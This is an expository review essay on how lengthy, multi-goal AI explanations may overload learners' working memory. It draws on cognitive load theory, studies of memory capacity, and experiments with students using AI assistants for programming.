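# Information overload in AI explanations: how too much guidance at once affects learning

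## Working memory, learning and AI explanations

AI tutors, coaches and decision aids give people guidance on a task in the form of explanations, hints, instructions and feedback. A language model can produce ten points in a few seconds, each with its reason, while a human teacher rarely has time for more than one or two. Working memory is the small, short-lived store in which a person holds and combines new information. Information overload, in this setting, is the idea that so much guidance at once can exceed a learner's working memory, so that they learn less than they would have from a shorter reply. The idea comes from cognitive load theory, a body of research on fitting teaching to the limits of memory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller and others began in the 1980s.

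A student three weeks into a first programming course writes a short program that asks for a username, goes through a list of accounts until it finds the name, and prints the record. She submits it, and an AI assistant replies with four comments, on correctness, style, speed and security. The first is that the loop stops one place too early, so the program never finds the last account. The second is that variable names like "a" and "x2" don't describe what they hold. The third is that searching a list gets slower as the list grows, and that a dictionary, which looks up an entry almost directly by its name, would avoid this. The fourth is that the program prints the user's password with the rest of the record.

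All four comments are right, and each serves a different goal, but acting on one can change what the others require. If the student switches to a dictionary, she removes the loop and its error, so she no longer needs to act on the comment about correctness. Some of the badly named variables disappear too. An experienced programmer sees this immediately, but the student has to work it out while still unsure what a dictionary is.

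### How much working memory holds

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people heard a list and immediately repeated it, and gave the famous estimate that they can usually recall about seven items. His more useful finding was that this limit depends more on the number of items than on how much information they contain. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits of information (one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options), and an isolated English word carries about 10. If memory held a fixed quantity of information, people who can repeat seven digits should manage only two or three random words, but they managed about five.

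Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of chunks, or familiar units, more or less regardless of how much each one contains. Someone new to telegraph code hears every dot and dash as a separate chunk, then learns to hear letters, then words, and so remembers longer stretches of a message. Sidney Smith trained himself to rename groups of binary digits as single numbers and could then repeat about 40 binary digits in a row, compared with nine for people who didn't use this method. Miller suspected that the recurrence of the number seven in unrelated experiments was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

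Later work lowered this figure. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed experiments that stopped people from grouping or rehearsing items, for instance by making them repeat a single word, and estimated that people can hold three to five chunks, about four on average. In his example, someone who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the string "fbicbsibmirs" can remember its twelve letters as four chunks. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (1998), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, estimated that people can deal with only two or three items when they have to compare or combine them, because relating items also uses up capacity. This lower figure is the relevant one for a student working out how four comments fit together.

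None of these numbers is settled. Cowan listed seven opposing views, including that elapsed time sets the limit and that different kinds of material have separate limits. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* also describes a long-running dispute between a "slots" account, in which memory holds about four items well and loses the rest, and a "resource" account, in which every added item makes the memory of all the others less precise. The dispute makes little difference for AI guidance, because a learner given five comments either loses the fifth or remembers all five less precisely.

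### What a person already knows

Working memory's limits apply to new information. Long-term memory, which stores what a person has learned, has no known limit, and it changes what working memory can do. Sweller and colleagues recount early evidence from chess. Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Grandmasters put most of the pieces back correctly, and weaker players far fewer. When William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test with pieces placed at random, the difference disappeared. So the masters did better because they had learned to recognise perhaps as many as 100,000 real positions, not because they had a larger working memory.

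A schema is an organised piece of knowledge in long-term memory that working memory can handle as one element. Sweller and colleagues give the example of a restaurant. The concept includes food, money, furniture, buildings and what waiters do, too much to hold in mind as separate facts, yet people can easily think about a restaurant. Similarly, a practised programmer can treat the advice "use a dictionary instead" as one element, while a student new to dictionaries has to process keys, values, a new syntax and the reason lookup is fast.

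A schema retrieved from long-term memory still takes up a place in working memory, but it saves the places its parts would have taken. In *Retrieval from long-term memory does not bypass working memory*, Mugno and Vickery (2025) had people hold some items in mind while retrieving something they had learned earlier, and their reports of the held items got worse. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) therefore seem to put it too strongly in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design: 20 Years Later* when they write that the limits of working memory "effectively disappeared" for information from long-term memory.

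### Element interactivity and the three kinds of load

Some material is hard because there is a lot of it, and some because its parts make sense only together. Element interactivity is the degree to which a person must consider pieces of information together to understand them. A chemistry student can learn that Fe stands for iron without thinking about Cu for copper, so even a long list of symbols puts little load on working memory at any one time. Getting from a/b = c to a = cb is a short task with a higher load, because the student has to see all at once that multiplying both sides by b keeps them equal and that b/b on the left cancels to 1. Some students avoid this by memorising that "the b moves to the right", which, as Sweller and colleagues note, reduces both the load and their understanding.

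Element interactivity depends on what the learner already knows as well as on the material. Sweller and colleagues illustrate this in their 2019 paper with the printed word "characteristics". A fluent reader takes it in as one element, without effort. Someone learning to read English has to identify each squiggle and hold them all in order, and may run out of working memory before reaching the end of the word.

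Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on working memory, and the theory divides it up by source. Intrinsic load is due to the complexity of the material for a person with given knowledge. Extraneous load is due to the way someone has chosen to present it, and a different presentation could avoid it: a diagram and a text that make no sense apart, for example, force the learner to match them up mentally. The third term, germane load, has had a less steady career. In 1998 Sweller and colleagues defined it as the effort that goes into building schemas, and counted it as a separate quantity. Instruction worked only as long as

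intrinsic + extraneous + germane ≤ working-memory capacity.

The trouble was a prediction that follows from this. Suppose a better layout removes two units of extraneous load and the learner puts both units into building schemas. Total load should stay exactly where it was. Numerous studies found that it fell. So by 2019 the same three researchers had taken germane load out of the sum, leaving

intrinsic + extraneous ≤ working-memory capacity,

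with "germane" now naming the working-memory resources that a learner devotes to the intrinsic part. Whether anyone can measure the kinds of load separately is a matter of dispute, but the revision has a consequence for AI tutors. An extra explanation can no longer count as a good sort of load in its own right. Either it belongs to what the learner has to understand, or it is in the way.

The assistant could reduce either kind of load in its four comments on the student's program. If it drops the remark about passwords, intrinsic load falls because there is less to learn, but the student learns nothing about passwords. If it keeps all four comments and mentions that the dictionary makes the loop repair unnecessary, extraneous load falls without reducing what she learns.

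### Explaining a decision and explaining a skill

"Explanation" has two meanings in work on AI. One is an account of a system's own decision, such as why a credit model refused a loan or which region of a scan led a diagnostic tool to report a tumour. People use these explanations mainly to judge whether to rely on the output or contest it. The other is an explanation of a subject or skill, such as how a dictionary finds an entry, and it succeeds if the person can later use the idea without help. A diagnostic tool's explanations might help a doctor use its warnings better without improving the doctor's ability to read scans. Many tools give both kinds of explanation. For example, when a driving coach recommends a later braking point and gives the reason, it justifies its advice and also teaches some driving.

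Both kinds of explanation use the same working memory, so experiments on either can provide evidence about overload. However, evidence that long explanations led people to make worse decisions does not show how those explanations affected learning.

### Learning and assisted performance

Learning here means a lasting gain that remains when the AI's help is gone. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) complain that research on AI in education keeps confusing learning with better performance while the help is available. They cite a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure "student learning" and reported a large effect on academic performance (0.7 standard deviations), which they think probably reflects immediate success on the task.

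Task performance and learning can move in opposite directions. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), Bergh, Vassar and two colleagues had computer science students, most of them near the start of their degree, solve three problems in C with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. Among the 55 students analysed, those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the code, against 69% for the others. Both groups then answered ten open questions about the tasks without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% against 53% straight away, and 39% against 52% two days later. Some questions asked about details of the submitted solutions, which favours people who wrote their own, so the gap may overstate the difference in programming knowledge. The ChatGPT users also reported a smaller rise in mental effort from task to task. That looks more like too little thinking, the main rival explanation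 for poor learning from AI, than too much load.

Other results are more favorable to AI. The Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) describes a large study in which AI improved students' performance on the task but made no significant difference to their conceptual understanding. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, and then tested everyone unaided. Access to AI raised scores, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. AI help therefore does not inherently harm learning, so an argument about overload has to specify which kinds of help do, and how.

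### The argument in four premises

Put as explicitly as possible, the argument runs:

1. New information must pass through limited working memory before a person can learn it.
2. Guidance on each goal uses part of that capacity.
3. The learner must hold or relate together the guidance that arrives together.
4. When demand exceeds capacity, learning suffers, and not only comfort.

If all four hold, an AI that comments on enough goals at once will teach less than it could have.

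The standard view is that learning passes through working memory, though psychologists still argue about how information moves from there into long-term memory. *Delayed memory for complex visual stimuli does not benefit from distraction* describes the classic disagreement, in which one school held that information is retained if it stays in the short-term store long enough, and another that retention depends on how deeply a person processes it. Whichever is right, the bottleneck shows up in experiments. In *Working Memory Constrains Long-Term Memory in Children and Adults*, Forsberg, Guitard and colleagues (2023) showed everyday objects in sequences of varying length to 82 schoolchildren and 42 young adults, and found that the load on working memory during viewing limited what participants could remember later.

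The premise that each goal takes up a share of working memory resembles an old finding about judgement. In experiments that Miller reviewed, listeners could transmit 2.5 bits of information when judging a tone's pitch and 2.3 when judging its loudness. When they judged both at once, they transmitted 3.1 bits, less than the sum of 4.8. They took in more overall but judged each attribute less accurately. Miller warned that this limit on judgement differs from the limit on memory span, so the result is only an analogy. The premise also has an exception, since a comment that the learner ignores or already understands takes up very little working memory.

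The third premise is the most open to doubt, because written comments stay on the screen. The student can read about the loop, fix it, forget about it and move on to the variable names without ever having four things in mind at once. Cognitive load theory allows for this, since people can learn elements one at a time when those elements don't interact. How far the comments depend on each other therefore matters more than how many there are. The premise holds when the comments do interact, as the ones about the loop and the dictionary do, or when something stops her from taking them in turn, such as a spoken delivery or a car moving at speed.

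There is now fairly direct evidence for the last premise. Greene, Guitard and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term representational costs of overloading working memory*, showed people pictures of objects in runs of two or six, at two pictures a second. They estimated that people could hold between four and five of the six, or about five if they were young, so the longer runs exceeded capacity only slightly. After all the runs and a minute of arithmetic, participants took a surprise memory test. Adults over 65 recognised 60% of the objects from runs of two and 52% of those from runs of six. The longer runs also weakened memory for gist, meaning the kind of object a person had seen, such as an apple, regardless of its colour. In a second experiment, the researchers told everyone about the final test at the start, but both young and older adults still recognised fewer objects from the longer runs.

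Pictures shown that quickly differ greatly from explanations, which a learner can reread and question. Greene and colleagues left open whether words would produce the same result. They expect the opposite result for long lists of related items that share one meaning, because each item repeats the same gist. Four comments on a program that all express one idea, such as that a program should reveal no more than its user needs, might teach that idea better than one comment would.

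## What counts as overload and how it is measured

Greene and colleagues could call a run of six pictures too long because they had a separate estimate of how many objects people can hold in mind. No such estimate exists for a page of AI comments, because the number of elements in a comment depends on the reader. A claim that guidance overloaded a learner therefore needs other evidence, which much of the research on overload lacks.

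### Amount, difficulty, effort, load and overload

Overload begins only when the demand on a person's working memory exceeds its capacity and some needed processing does not happen. People also use the word loosely for cognitive load, amount, difficulty and effort. Cognitive load is the demand itself, whether or not the person meets it, so it can rise a long way without any overload. Amount is how much information there is, which anyone can count in words or comments without knowing the reader. Difficulty is how likely a particular person is to fail at the task. Effort is how much of their capacity the person puts in, which is partly up to them.

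Suppose the programming student asks an assistant how to install a code editor and gets forty steps, most of which are just clicking "Next". Although the answer is long, the load on her working memory stays low because she only has to keep one step in mind at a time. She may still get bored or lose her place.

"The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is a grammatical English sentence of nine words, all of which a child knows. Most readers still can't follow it the first time, because they have to remember three nouns until they reach the verbs and then match them up in reverse order. "The dog chased the cat that bit the rat that died" is two words longer but easy to follow, so its load is lower. Since both sentences describe the same events, all the extra load in the shorter one is extraneous.

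A hard exercise can put a high load on a student without exceeding her capacity. Suppose she looks for the error in her loop with pencil and paper, writing down the counter's value at each pass. The work is difficult, but the old values are on the paper, so she only has to compare the current one with the length of the list. When she sees that the loop ends before it reaches the last account, she has learned something about loops that she can use in her next program.

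Effort can even fall as load rises. A student who gets a page of comments far too difficult for her may stop reading after the second one. Understanding the whole page would still take more mental capacity than she has, but she is now making almost no effort.

### Information load and the inverted U

The phrase "information overload" has a separate history from cognitive load theory. It spread in the 1960s and 1970s through research on organisations and decisions, which was mostly about how well people decide, not how much they learn. Harold Schroder, Michael Driver and Siegfried Streufert set out the best-known claim from that research in 1967, as part of what they called complexity theory. They claimed that as people receive more information, they use it better up to a point and then worse, so a graph of performance against information looks like an upside-down U. They called the amount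 of information the "information load", which is confusing because "load" in cognitive load theory means a demand on working memory.

Later versions of the theory narrowed the claim. As Streufert and Streufert (1982) explain in *Effects of Load Stressors on Performance in a Multidimensional Visual-Motor Task*, the inverted U applies to complex performance, in which a person combines several pieces of information into related actions. Simple performance, in which one event calls for one response, rises with the amount of information and then levels off at a maximum. The evidence they cite for simple performance includes a 1955 experiment in which pianists played random printed notes to a faster and faster metronome.

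Streufert, Driver and Haun (1967), in *Components of response rate in complex decision-making*, put people in a simulation and varied how much information they received. As the information increased, strategic decisions that fitted together with others became more frequent at first, then less frequent, while simple retaliation kept increasing.

This is the most relevant of the early findings to AI guidance because it suggests how an overloaded student would behave. She would keep working through the comments one by one, perhaps faster than before, but miss the connection between the loop and the dictionary. Anyone who counted the comments she acted on would record an improvement.

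Streufert and Streufert looked for the same pattern in a video game resembling Pac-Man. Twenty-five men steered a scoop through passageways to collect squares while avoiding two, four, six or eight moving dots. Hitting a dot counted as an error. A separate strategy score rewarded players for collecting squares in an order that avoided going back through empty passages. They reported that the effects of load resembled those in complex decisions. However, the players' own ratings of difficulty rose in a straight line with the number of dots, so the ratings don't show where performance starts to decline.

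Consumer research produced the most quoted results. *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load* (Jacoby, Speller and Kohn, 1974) varied the number of brands and the number of facts about each brand, with three levels of each. Shoppers felt more satisfied with more information but made poorer choices. *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load: Replication and Extension* (Jacoby, Speller and Berning, 1974), a follow-up with 192 housewives, again found signs of a limit on how much information consumers can use. However, a shopper who picks at random is less likely to choose the best brand when there are more brands, so part of any fall in correct choices may have nothing to do with memory.

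*An Experimental Evaluation of Information Overload in a Production Environment* describes a longer task, in which 22 graduate business students spent a whole weekend planning production in a computer simulation. Students given summary statistics made better decisions than those given the raw data, but were less confident. The comparison can't show an inverted U, because that takes at least three points and the study compared only two. Summarising also does some of the analysis for students, which would help them even if they could easily have handled the raw figures.

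Even a perfect inverted U, in which learning rises and then falls as comments are added, would not establish overload, because the student may simply have run out of time. Suppose the programming student has ten minutes and needs two minutes of thought to understand any one comment. She can learn all five if she gets five comments, but if she gets ten and spends one minute on each, she learns none. Her learning follows the inverted U even though she never had too much in mind at once.

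### The charge of circularity

Critics in educational research have for years raised a related problem with cognitive load theory. Researchers give two groups the same lesson in different formats, and one group scores lower on the test. The researchers infer that the lower-scoring group's format imposed too much load, then use that load to explain the low score. This explanation is circular because the low score was their only evidence for the load.

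Having three kinds of load made this worse. While germane load still counted as a separate quantity, researchers could call the extra load of a more demanding lesson germane if students learned more from it and extraneous if they learned less, so no result could count against the theory. The labels are also hard to assign in advance. If an AI tutor gives a student both a graph and a formula for the same relationship, matching them up could count as extraneous load, because one of them is redundant, or as germane load, because working out how they correspond is a good way to understand the relationship.

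In their 2019 review, Sweller and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They write that many of the experiments behind the theory's original teaching recommendations did not try to measure load. Researchers derived a technique from the theory and, if it improved test results, took this as support for the theory. Sweller and colleagues defend the theory by arguing that its predictions can fail and that they have changed it when the data contradicted it, as they did with germane load.

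The best evidence for this defence comes from experiments on element interactivity. When the steps of a mathematical problem depended on each other, students learned more from studying a complete solution than from trying to solve the problem themselves. The result reversed for a set of definitions, which can be learned one at a time, and students who had to produce the answers did better. Researchers can judge whether elements interact before anyone takes a test, so the prediction does not depend on the scores and the argument is not circular. Other explanations are still possible, though. Perhaps producing an answer helps people remember it only when they can get it right, which they can do more often with a definition than with a long problem.

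Sweller and colleagues also argue that measures of complexity which ignore the reader's knowledge are "largely useless". If they are right, researchers cannot tell from a word count or readability score whether an AI reply will overload someone. This makes it more important to test what learners know beforehand, because otherwise a researcher who sees poor results can always decide afterwards that the learners knew too little. Sweller and colleagues add that most of the theory's data come from randomised controlled trials. These trials are good evidence that the recommended formats work, but much weaker evidence that they work by reducing load.

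### Ratings, secondary tasks and bodily signals

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need a measure of load that does not depend on how much people learned. The most common one is a single question. In the version Fred Paas introduced in 1992, learners rate the mental effort a task took after finishing it, from one ("very, very low") to nine ("very, very high"). Researchers then compare the average ratings of each group. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a longer questionnaire on which people separately rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did.

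Ratings are easy to collect, and Sweller and colleagues defend them as sensitive to small differences and, in comparisons, as valid as physiological measures. They also note that researchers use ratings inconsistently. Some use scales of five or seven points instead of nine, and many collect a single rating at the end, which comes out higher than the average of ratings after each task. Some ask about difficulty instead of effort, which can produce a very different answer, since a student who gives up on a page of comments could truthfully report extreme difficulty and hardly any effort.

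A single rating also can't separate intrinsic from extraneous load. Jimmie Leppink and others developed a ten-item questionnaire to do this, and Sweller and colleagues consider its results promising but in need of more evidence. To answer it, a learner has to know whether the subject was hard or the explanation was bad, and a beginner may be unable to tell.

Students often mistake ease of reading for understanding, and they may take hard work as a sign that they have learned a lot. Sweller and colleagues suggest better signs of learning, such as whether the student can produce keywords for the text an hour later or explain the solution to a classmate. Language models write fluent prose about almost anything, so students may overestimate how well they understand it.

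Secondary tasks measure load without asking learners to rate it. The learner does the main task while also doing something trivial, such as tapping a steady rhythm with one foot. As the main task takes up more of the learner's capacity, less is left for tapping, so the rhythm should become less regular. Researchers can track this from moment to moment. However, tapping also takes up some capacity, so the measurement disturbs the learning. It also doesn't distinguish one kind of load from another. Steady tapping can mean that the guidance was easy or that the student has given up and stopped reading it, since both leave capacity for tapping.

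Researchers can also record signals from the body, including the brain's electrical activity, pupil width, blinking and how long the eyes rest on one place. The learner does not have to answer questions or do a second task. However, these signals are less specific than they seem. Pupils widen with load in young adults, but Sweller and colleagues cite an experiment that did not find this in older adults. Some researchers now also estimate load from chat transcripts, without attaching anything to the learner.

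All these measures share a more basic weakness. They can show that one lesson imposed more load than another, but not whether the load exceeded students' capacity, which is what makes it overload. If one group's average rating is seven and another's is five, both groups may have been within their limits, or both beyond them, because no number on the scale marks that limit. An average can also hide a brief peak, and a few seconds of overload at the crucial step may be enough for a student to lose track of the argument.

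### Reading code with an AI assistant

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured load from a current AI assistant with both ratings and a secondary task. Their participants were 20 students from Java courses at Colorado State University. The researchers call them novices, though half had at least three years' experience with Java. Each student read six pieces of Java code, about 30 to 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, the student could ask Google's chatbot Gemini anything about the code, in a browser on a second monitor. After each piece, the student answered four multiple-choice questions without the AI but with the code still on the screen.

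A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every three to five seconds throughout the reading and the quiz, and the student pressed a button on the thumb as soon as they felt it. The researchers discarded presses within a tenth of a second of the vibration as accidents, counted anything later than two and a half seconds as a miss, and compared the remaining response times. They also excluded periods when students were typing to Gemini, because students are slower to press the button when their hands are on the keyboard. Including those periods would have made the difference larger.

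Reaction times were 11.2% longer with AI. The difference was 12.7% during reading and 6.93% in the quiz, when nobody had the AI any more. This difference appeared with short, medium and long code, and the researchers found no sign that it depended on Java experience. Yet the students' ratings did not differ significantly on the NASA-TLX or on a single question about how easy the task was. White and colleagues conclude that people do not notice the extra work an AI assistant causes.

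That may be true, and it would fit the shoppers and business students from 1974, whose satisfaction or confidence was also a poor guide to how well they were doing. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on reaction times, because twenty people are too few to establish that two sets of ratings are equal. The students also gave their ratings after the quiz, so each rating covered time both with and without the AI.

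The slower reactions in the quiz are harder to interpret. White and colleagues suggest that the AI had kept students from firmly understanding the code, which left them with more work once the AI was gone. About a quarter of the students said they let the AI's explanations replace their own reading, and since the code stayed visible, some of them may have been reading it properly for the first time during the quiz. But they could also have been tired from the minutes before. The test scores don't help decide between these explanations, because the averages were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. Students got full marks on about half of all the tasks, so the quiz was too easy to reveal much of a difference in understanding.

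The experiment is even weaker as evidence about overload. Students with the AI reacted to the vibrations about a tenth more slowly, but they responded to 93% of them, compared with 97% without it, and answered four in five questions correctly. Most seem to have had enough capacity to handle the load. White and colleagues also note that a higher load can reflect closer engagement, which helps people remember.

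The extra load also had several possible sources. Besides reading explanations, students had to think of questions, look back and forth between two screens, and decide whether to believe the answers. They chose their own questions, so the researchers did not control how much explanation anyone received. One remark comes close to the claim about overload, but it is from a single student, who complained of "excessive and incomprehensive writing by the ai" and said this made them miss information they would have got from the code.

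### What a non-circular test requires

To test whether simultaneous guidance overloads learners, researchers would have to vary the timing of the guidance and keep everything else as similar as possible. One group of programming students could get four comments on a program all at once, and another could get the same comments, word for word, one at a time. Both groups would use the same window and have the same total time. Then neither the amount of text nor the work of operating a chatbot could explain a difference between the groups.

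Some students in each group should get comments that interact, like those about the loop and the dictionary, and others should get comments they can deal with separately. People who never see the test scores should decide which comments interact, after a pretest of what the students know. A vibration task would measure load while the students read, and an eye tracker would show who had stopped reading. A few days later, everyone would write and repair programs without AI.

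If overload is the problem, students who get four related comments at once should react more slowly while reading and learn less than students who get them one at a time. Both differences should be smaller when the comments are unrelated. If the students who get all four at once learn less but react just as fast while reading, something other than load is the cause. If they react more slowly but learn just as much, the load increased but stayed within their capacity.

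To find the limit, researchers would need to test replies of several sizes, such as two, four, six and eight comments, and give students time in proportion. They would also need to predict, from each student's pretest, the size at which learning should begin to fall. Without that prediction, they could once again place the limit wherever scores happened to drop.

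## How several goals compete for the same capacity

To predict how many comments a student can learn from at once, a researcher has to consider how many goals the comments address, because four comments on one goal and four comments on four goals can make very different demands on working memory. A goal is one thing the student is trying to achieve or improve. Goals compete for working memory because the student has to hold them in mind, work out how they affect each other, and avoid mixing them up.

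### Holding, relating and confusing goals

Holding several goals in mind takes up capacity, even when the goals are unrelated. Suppose an AI coach speaks to a novice racing driver through an earpiece, advising her on three goals: her line through the corners, her braking and her gear changes. As she approaches a corner, she has to remember all three. If she concentrates on braking, she may forget the gears, even though she knows what to do with them. A note on the dashboard listing the goals would help her remember them.

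The note would not help her see how the goals affect each other. If she brakes later, she enters the corner faster, and the line that worked on the previous lap now takes her off the track. So she has to think about both together, rather than perfect her line first and then add later braking.

Interference is confusion between similar pieces of information, which makes one of them harder to remember or use. Suppose the coach tells the driver to brake later at corner three and earlier at corner seven, and she swaps the corners. She had enough capacity for two instructions, and would probably have followed both if they had been less alike, such as braking later at corner three and changing down sooner at corner seven.

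When people learn less with more goals, any of these could be the cause, and the remedy depends on which one it is. Halving the advice helps a driver who had too much to keep in mind, but it may not help one who keeps confusing corners three and seven.

### An illustration with nine elements

Suppose each of the driver's goals has three elements to learn. For her line, they are where to turn in, where to come closest to the inside of the corner and where to let the car run wide. For braking, they are where to start, how hard to press and when to let go. For the gears, they are which gear the corner needs, when to change down and when to change up.

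If she practises only her line, she has three elements to deal with, which form three pairs she may need to relate. If she works on all three goals at once, she has nine elements. If the goals are independent, only the three pairs within each goal matter, nine in total. But if every element affects every other, all the pairs matter. Since n elements form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, that makes 9 × 8/2 = 36, twelve times as many as when she practises only her line.

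With enough practice, each goal becomes a schema, so "the usual line" counts as one element instead of three. The learner is again handling three elements, but is now working on all the goals at once.

| Situation | Elements | Pairs to relate |
|---|---|---|
| One goal on its own | 3 | 3 |
| Three independent goals together | 9 | 9 |
| Three goals in which everything interacts | 9 | 36 |
| Three goals, each now a schema | 3 | 3 at most |

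This arithmetic is only an illustration. Cognitive load theorists count elements rather than pairs, and 36 pairs are not necessarily four times as hard as nine. Real goals usually fall between the two middle rows. For example, when the driver shifts up after a corner has little effect on where she should have started braking. The load in the row for independent goals is also higher than it needs to be, because with enough time she could deal with those goals one at a time and never have more than three elements in mind.

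### How researchers count elements

Researchers count elements in real lessons, but the number depends on what the student already knows. In *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023) count 28 interacting elements for a beginner solving "a/b = c, solve for a". They start with the five symbols of the equation and the instruction to solve it, then add each thing the student has to notice or do to reach a = cb. For an expert who remembers the whole procedure, they count one element.

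Whoever does the counting therefore has to know what the students already know. Chen and colleagues suggest finding out through pretests, interviews, students' ratings of their own knowledge, or concept maps, in which students draw the ideas in a subject and the links between them. They also cite a review that found 24 definitions of task complexity, only two of which take prior knowledge into account. One of the 24 is the number of goals. Counting the goals in an AI's reply, like counting its words, ignores what the student already knows.

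Deciding which elements interact also takes judgement, and some published counts are hard to reconcile. Chen and colleagues count four interacting elements when a beginner memorises that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height. They count only one when a student memorises the much longer formula for sin(A + B), reasoning that its symbols can be memorised independently. In a paragraph about Kleefstra syndrome, a rare genetic condition, they count at least 16, including distinctive facial features, motor difficulties and hand biting. Yet a student could surely learn many of these symptoms one at a time, as they would chemical symbols.

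They acknowledge this problem, calling the counts estimates and noting that most examples come from well-structured subjects such as mathematics and that most experiments test only very large differences. The counts are precise enough to distinguish a list of symbols from a chemical equation, but not to determine whether an AI tutor should stop at three comments or four, particularly as most AI guidance is prose.

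Even a perfect count would not measure the load on a particular person. Beckmann, in *Taming a beast of burden*, found that people's capacity for processing information affects how much a task's complexity adds to their cognitive load. Two students who know equally little might therefore cope differently with the same explanation of dictionaries.

### Learning with one to four goals

Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of goals directly. Participants saw six images, one at a time in mixed order, and learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each. Every image appeared 12 times in a block. In some blocks, the right key produced "+1". In others, it produced an abstract picture that counted as that trial's goal, and the wrong key produced a different picture. Just before each trial,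 participants saw both pictures labeled "Goal" and "Nongoal", so they always knew which one meant success.

In Experiment 1, with 54 people in the analysis, a block used one, two, three or four pairs of goal and nongoal pictures. Only one pair applied on any trial, so adding goals did not increase how much people had to remember at once. But people learned the keys less well when a block contained more goals. The paper compares these results with two other experiments. Accuracy with one goal was similar to the 71% that another group reached in its first block with a single fixed goal, and accuracy with four was similar to the 57% of a group whose goal changed on every trial. Guessing would give 33%.

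The participants had not lost track of the current goal. They also had to press a separate key to "collect" each goal picture, and they did this just as accurately with four goals as with one. The damage was to what they learned from the result. Molinaro and Collins modelled this with a standard equation for learning from rewards:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The estimate is how good a key seems for a given image, the result is 1 for a goal picture and 0 for a nongoal picture, and the learning rate, α, is how far one result changes the estimate. Of the model versions that let different parts vary between kinds of block, the one that varied α matched people's behaviour best. So people with more goals appear to have learned less from each result, and not merely to have pressed more keys at random.

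Molinaro and Collins think participants tried to keep all the goals in working memory, although they did not need to, and looked for a simple rule that covered them all. But interference could also explain the results of Experiment 1, because with four pairs there were more pictures to confuse and each picture came up less often.

They ran Experiment 2 to separate these explanations. The pictures were now eight simple figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. Four were goals. In some blocks, one feature was enough to identify the goals, for instance when only the goals were filled in. In others, people had to consider all three features. The number of figures and how often each appeared were the same in both kinds of block. The 51 people in the analysis learned the keys better when a simple rule covered all the goals. By their second block of each kind, they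 got 71% right with a simple rule and 61% without one.

Four goals that fit one rule did less harm than four that didn't, as one would expect if a rule takes up less of a limited capacity than a list does. This is evidence against the idea that goals do harm just by being numerous or unfamiliar. Interference may still have played a part, because in the blocks without a simple rule, a goal figure more often differed from a nongoal figure in only one feature, which also made the figures easier to mix up.

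Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence of interference. Some pairs of pictures swapped labels across trials, so each picture was the goal on half the trials and the nongoal on the other half. People got 55% right with these pictures, compared with 62% when the labels stayed the same. The correct label appeared before every trial, so people didn't need to remember earlier labels, but those labels seem to have interfered anyway. A student might have similar trouble with an AI tutor that praises short variable names for readability in one reply and criticises them for vagueness in the next.

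Goals also took up less capacity as people used them. People got 80% right in blocks with points, but 67% when the goal pictures changed on every trial. When the same pair of pictures was used for the whole session, they got 77%, and by the last repetitions in a block they did almost as well as with points. This fits the last row of the driving table, where a familiar goal takes up a single place.

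These experiments tested feedback, not explanations. The pictures showed people whether they had succeeded, but not why. The goals were also unusually alike, since each was just another sign that someone had pressed the right key, whereas correctness and speed require different things of a programmer. And Molinaro and Collins measured accuracy during the task, not days later. The experiments therefore support the premise that additional goals use up capacity, even when a person could ignore most of them, but they don't show how much explanations of several goals would add.

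### When pursuing a goal crowds out learning

A single goal can be a burden if reaching it requires subgoals. Sweller and Levine described this in 1982, in work on what became known as the goal-free effect, the oldest effect in cognitive load theory. People often learn more from a problem when nobody gives them a specific target. Sweller and colleagues illustrate the effect with a problem that asks how far a car has travelled if it accelerates steadily from rest for one minute and reaches 2 kilometres per minute.

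A student new to physics will probably work backwards. She needs a distance, and remembers that distance is average speed times time. She has the time but not the average speed, so finding that becomes a subgoal. The speed rose evenly from 0 to 2 kilometres per minute, so the average was 1 kilometre per minute and the car travelled 1 kilometre. This method is called means-ends analysis, because at each step the solver looks for a means of getting closer to the end. It works, but the student has to keep in mind what she knows, what she wants, the gap between them, the formulas that might close it, and the subgoal she is on. That may leave little capacity for noticing what kind of problem it is and which formula suits it.

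The goal-free version describes the same car and asks the student to calculate as many quantities as she can. She might find the average speed, then the distance, then the acceleration. At each step she only has to see what follows from what she already has. She does much the same arithmetic with less to hold in mind, and every step is practice in recognising when a formula applies.

*Instructional compensation for age-related cognitive declines* (2001) describes an experiment that fits this explanation. Young and old adults learned their way through a computer maze, with either a specific goal or a general one. The young adults did better throughout, but their advantage was much smaller when the goal was general. If working memory declines with age, a task that demands less of it should narrow the gap between young and old.

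Not everyone agrees that load is the reason. In *The Impact of Goal Specificity on Strategy Use*, Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak contrast Sweller's view with John Anderson's opposing view from 1987, that people build efficient skills by working towards specific goals. They suggest that a goal matters because it changes people's strategy. With a specific target, people do whatever brings them closer to it and are less likely to test ideas about how something works. In an experiment on a complex system, people with a specific goal solved the first problem, but when the goal changed they did worse than people who had explored the system methodically. On this account, the people with a specific goal had capacity to spare but used it for something other than finding the system's rules.

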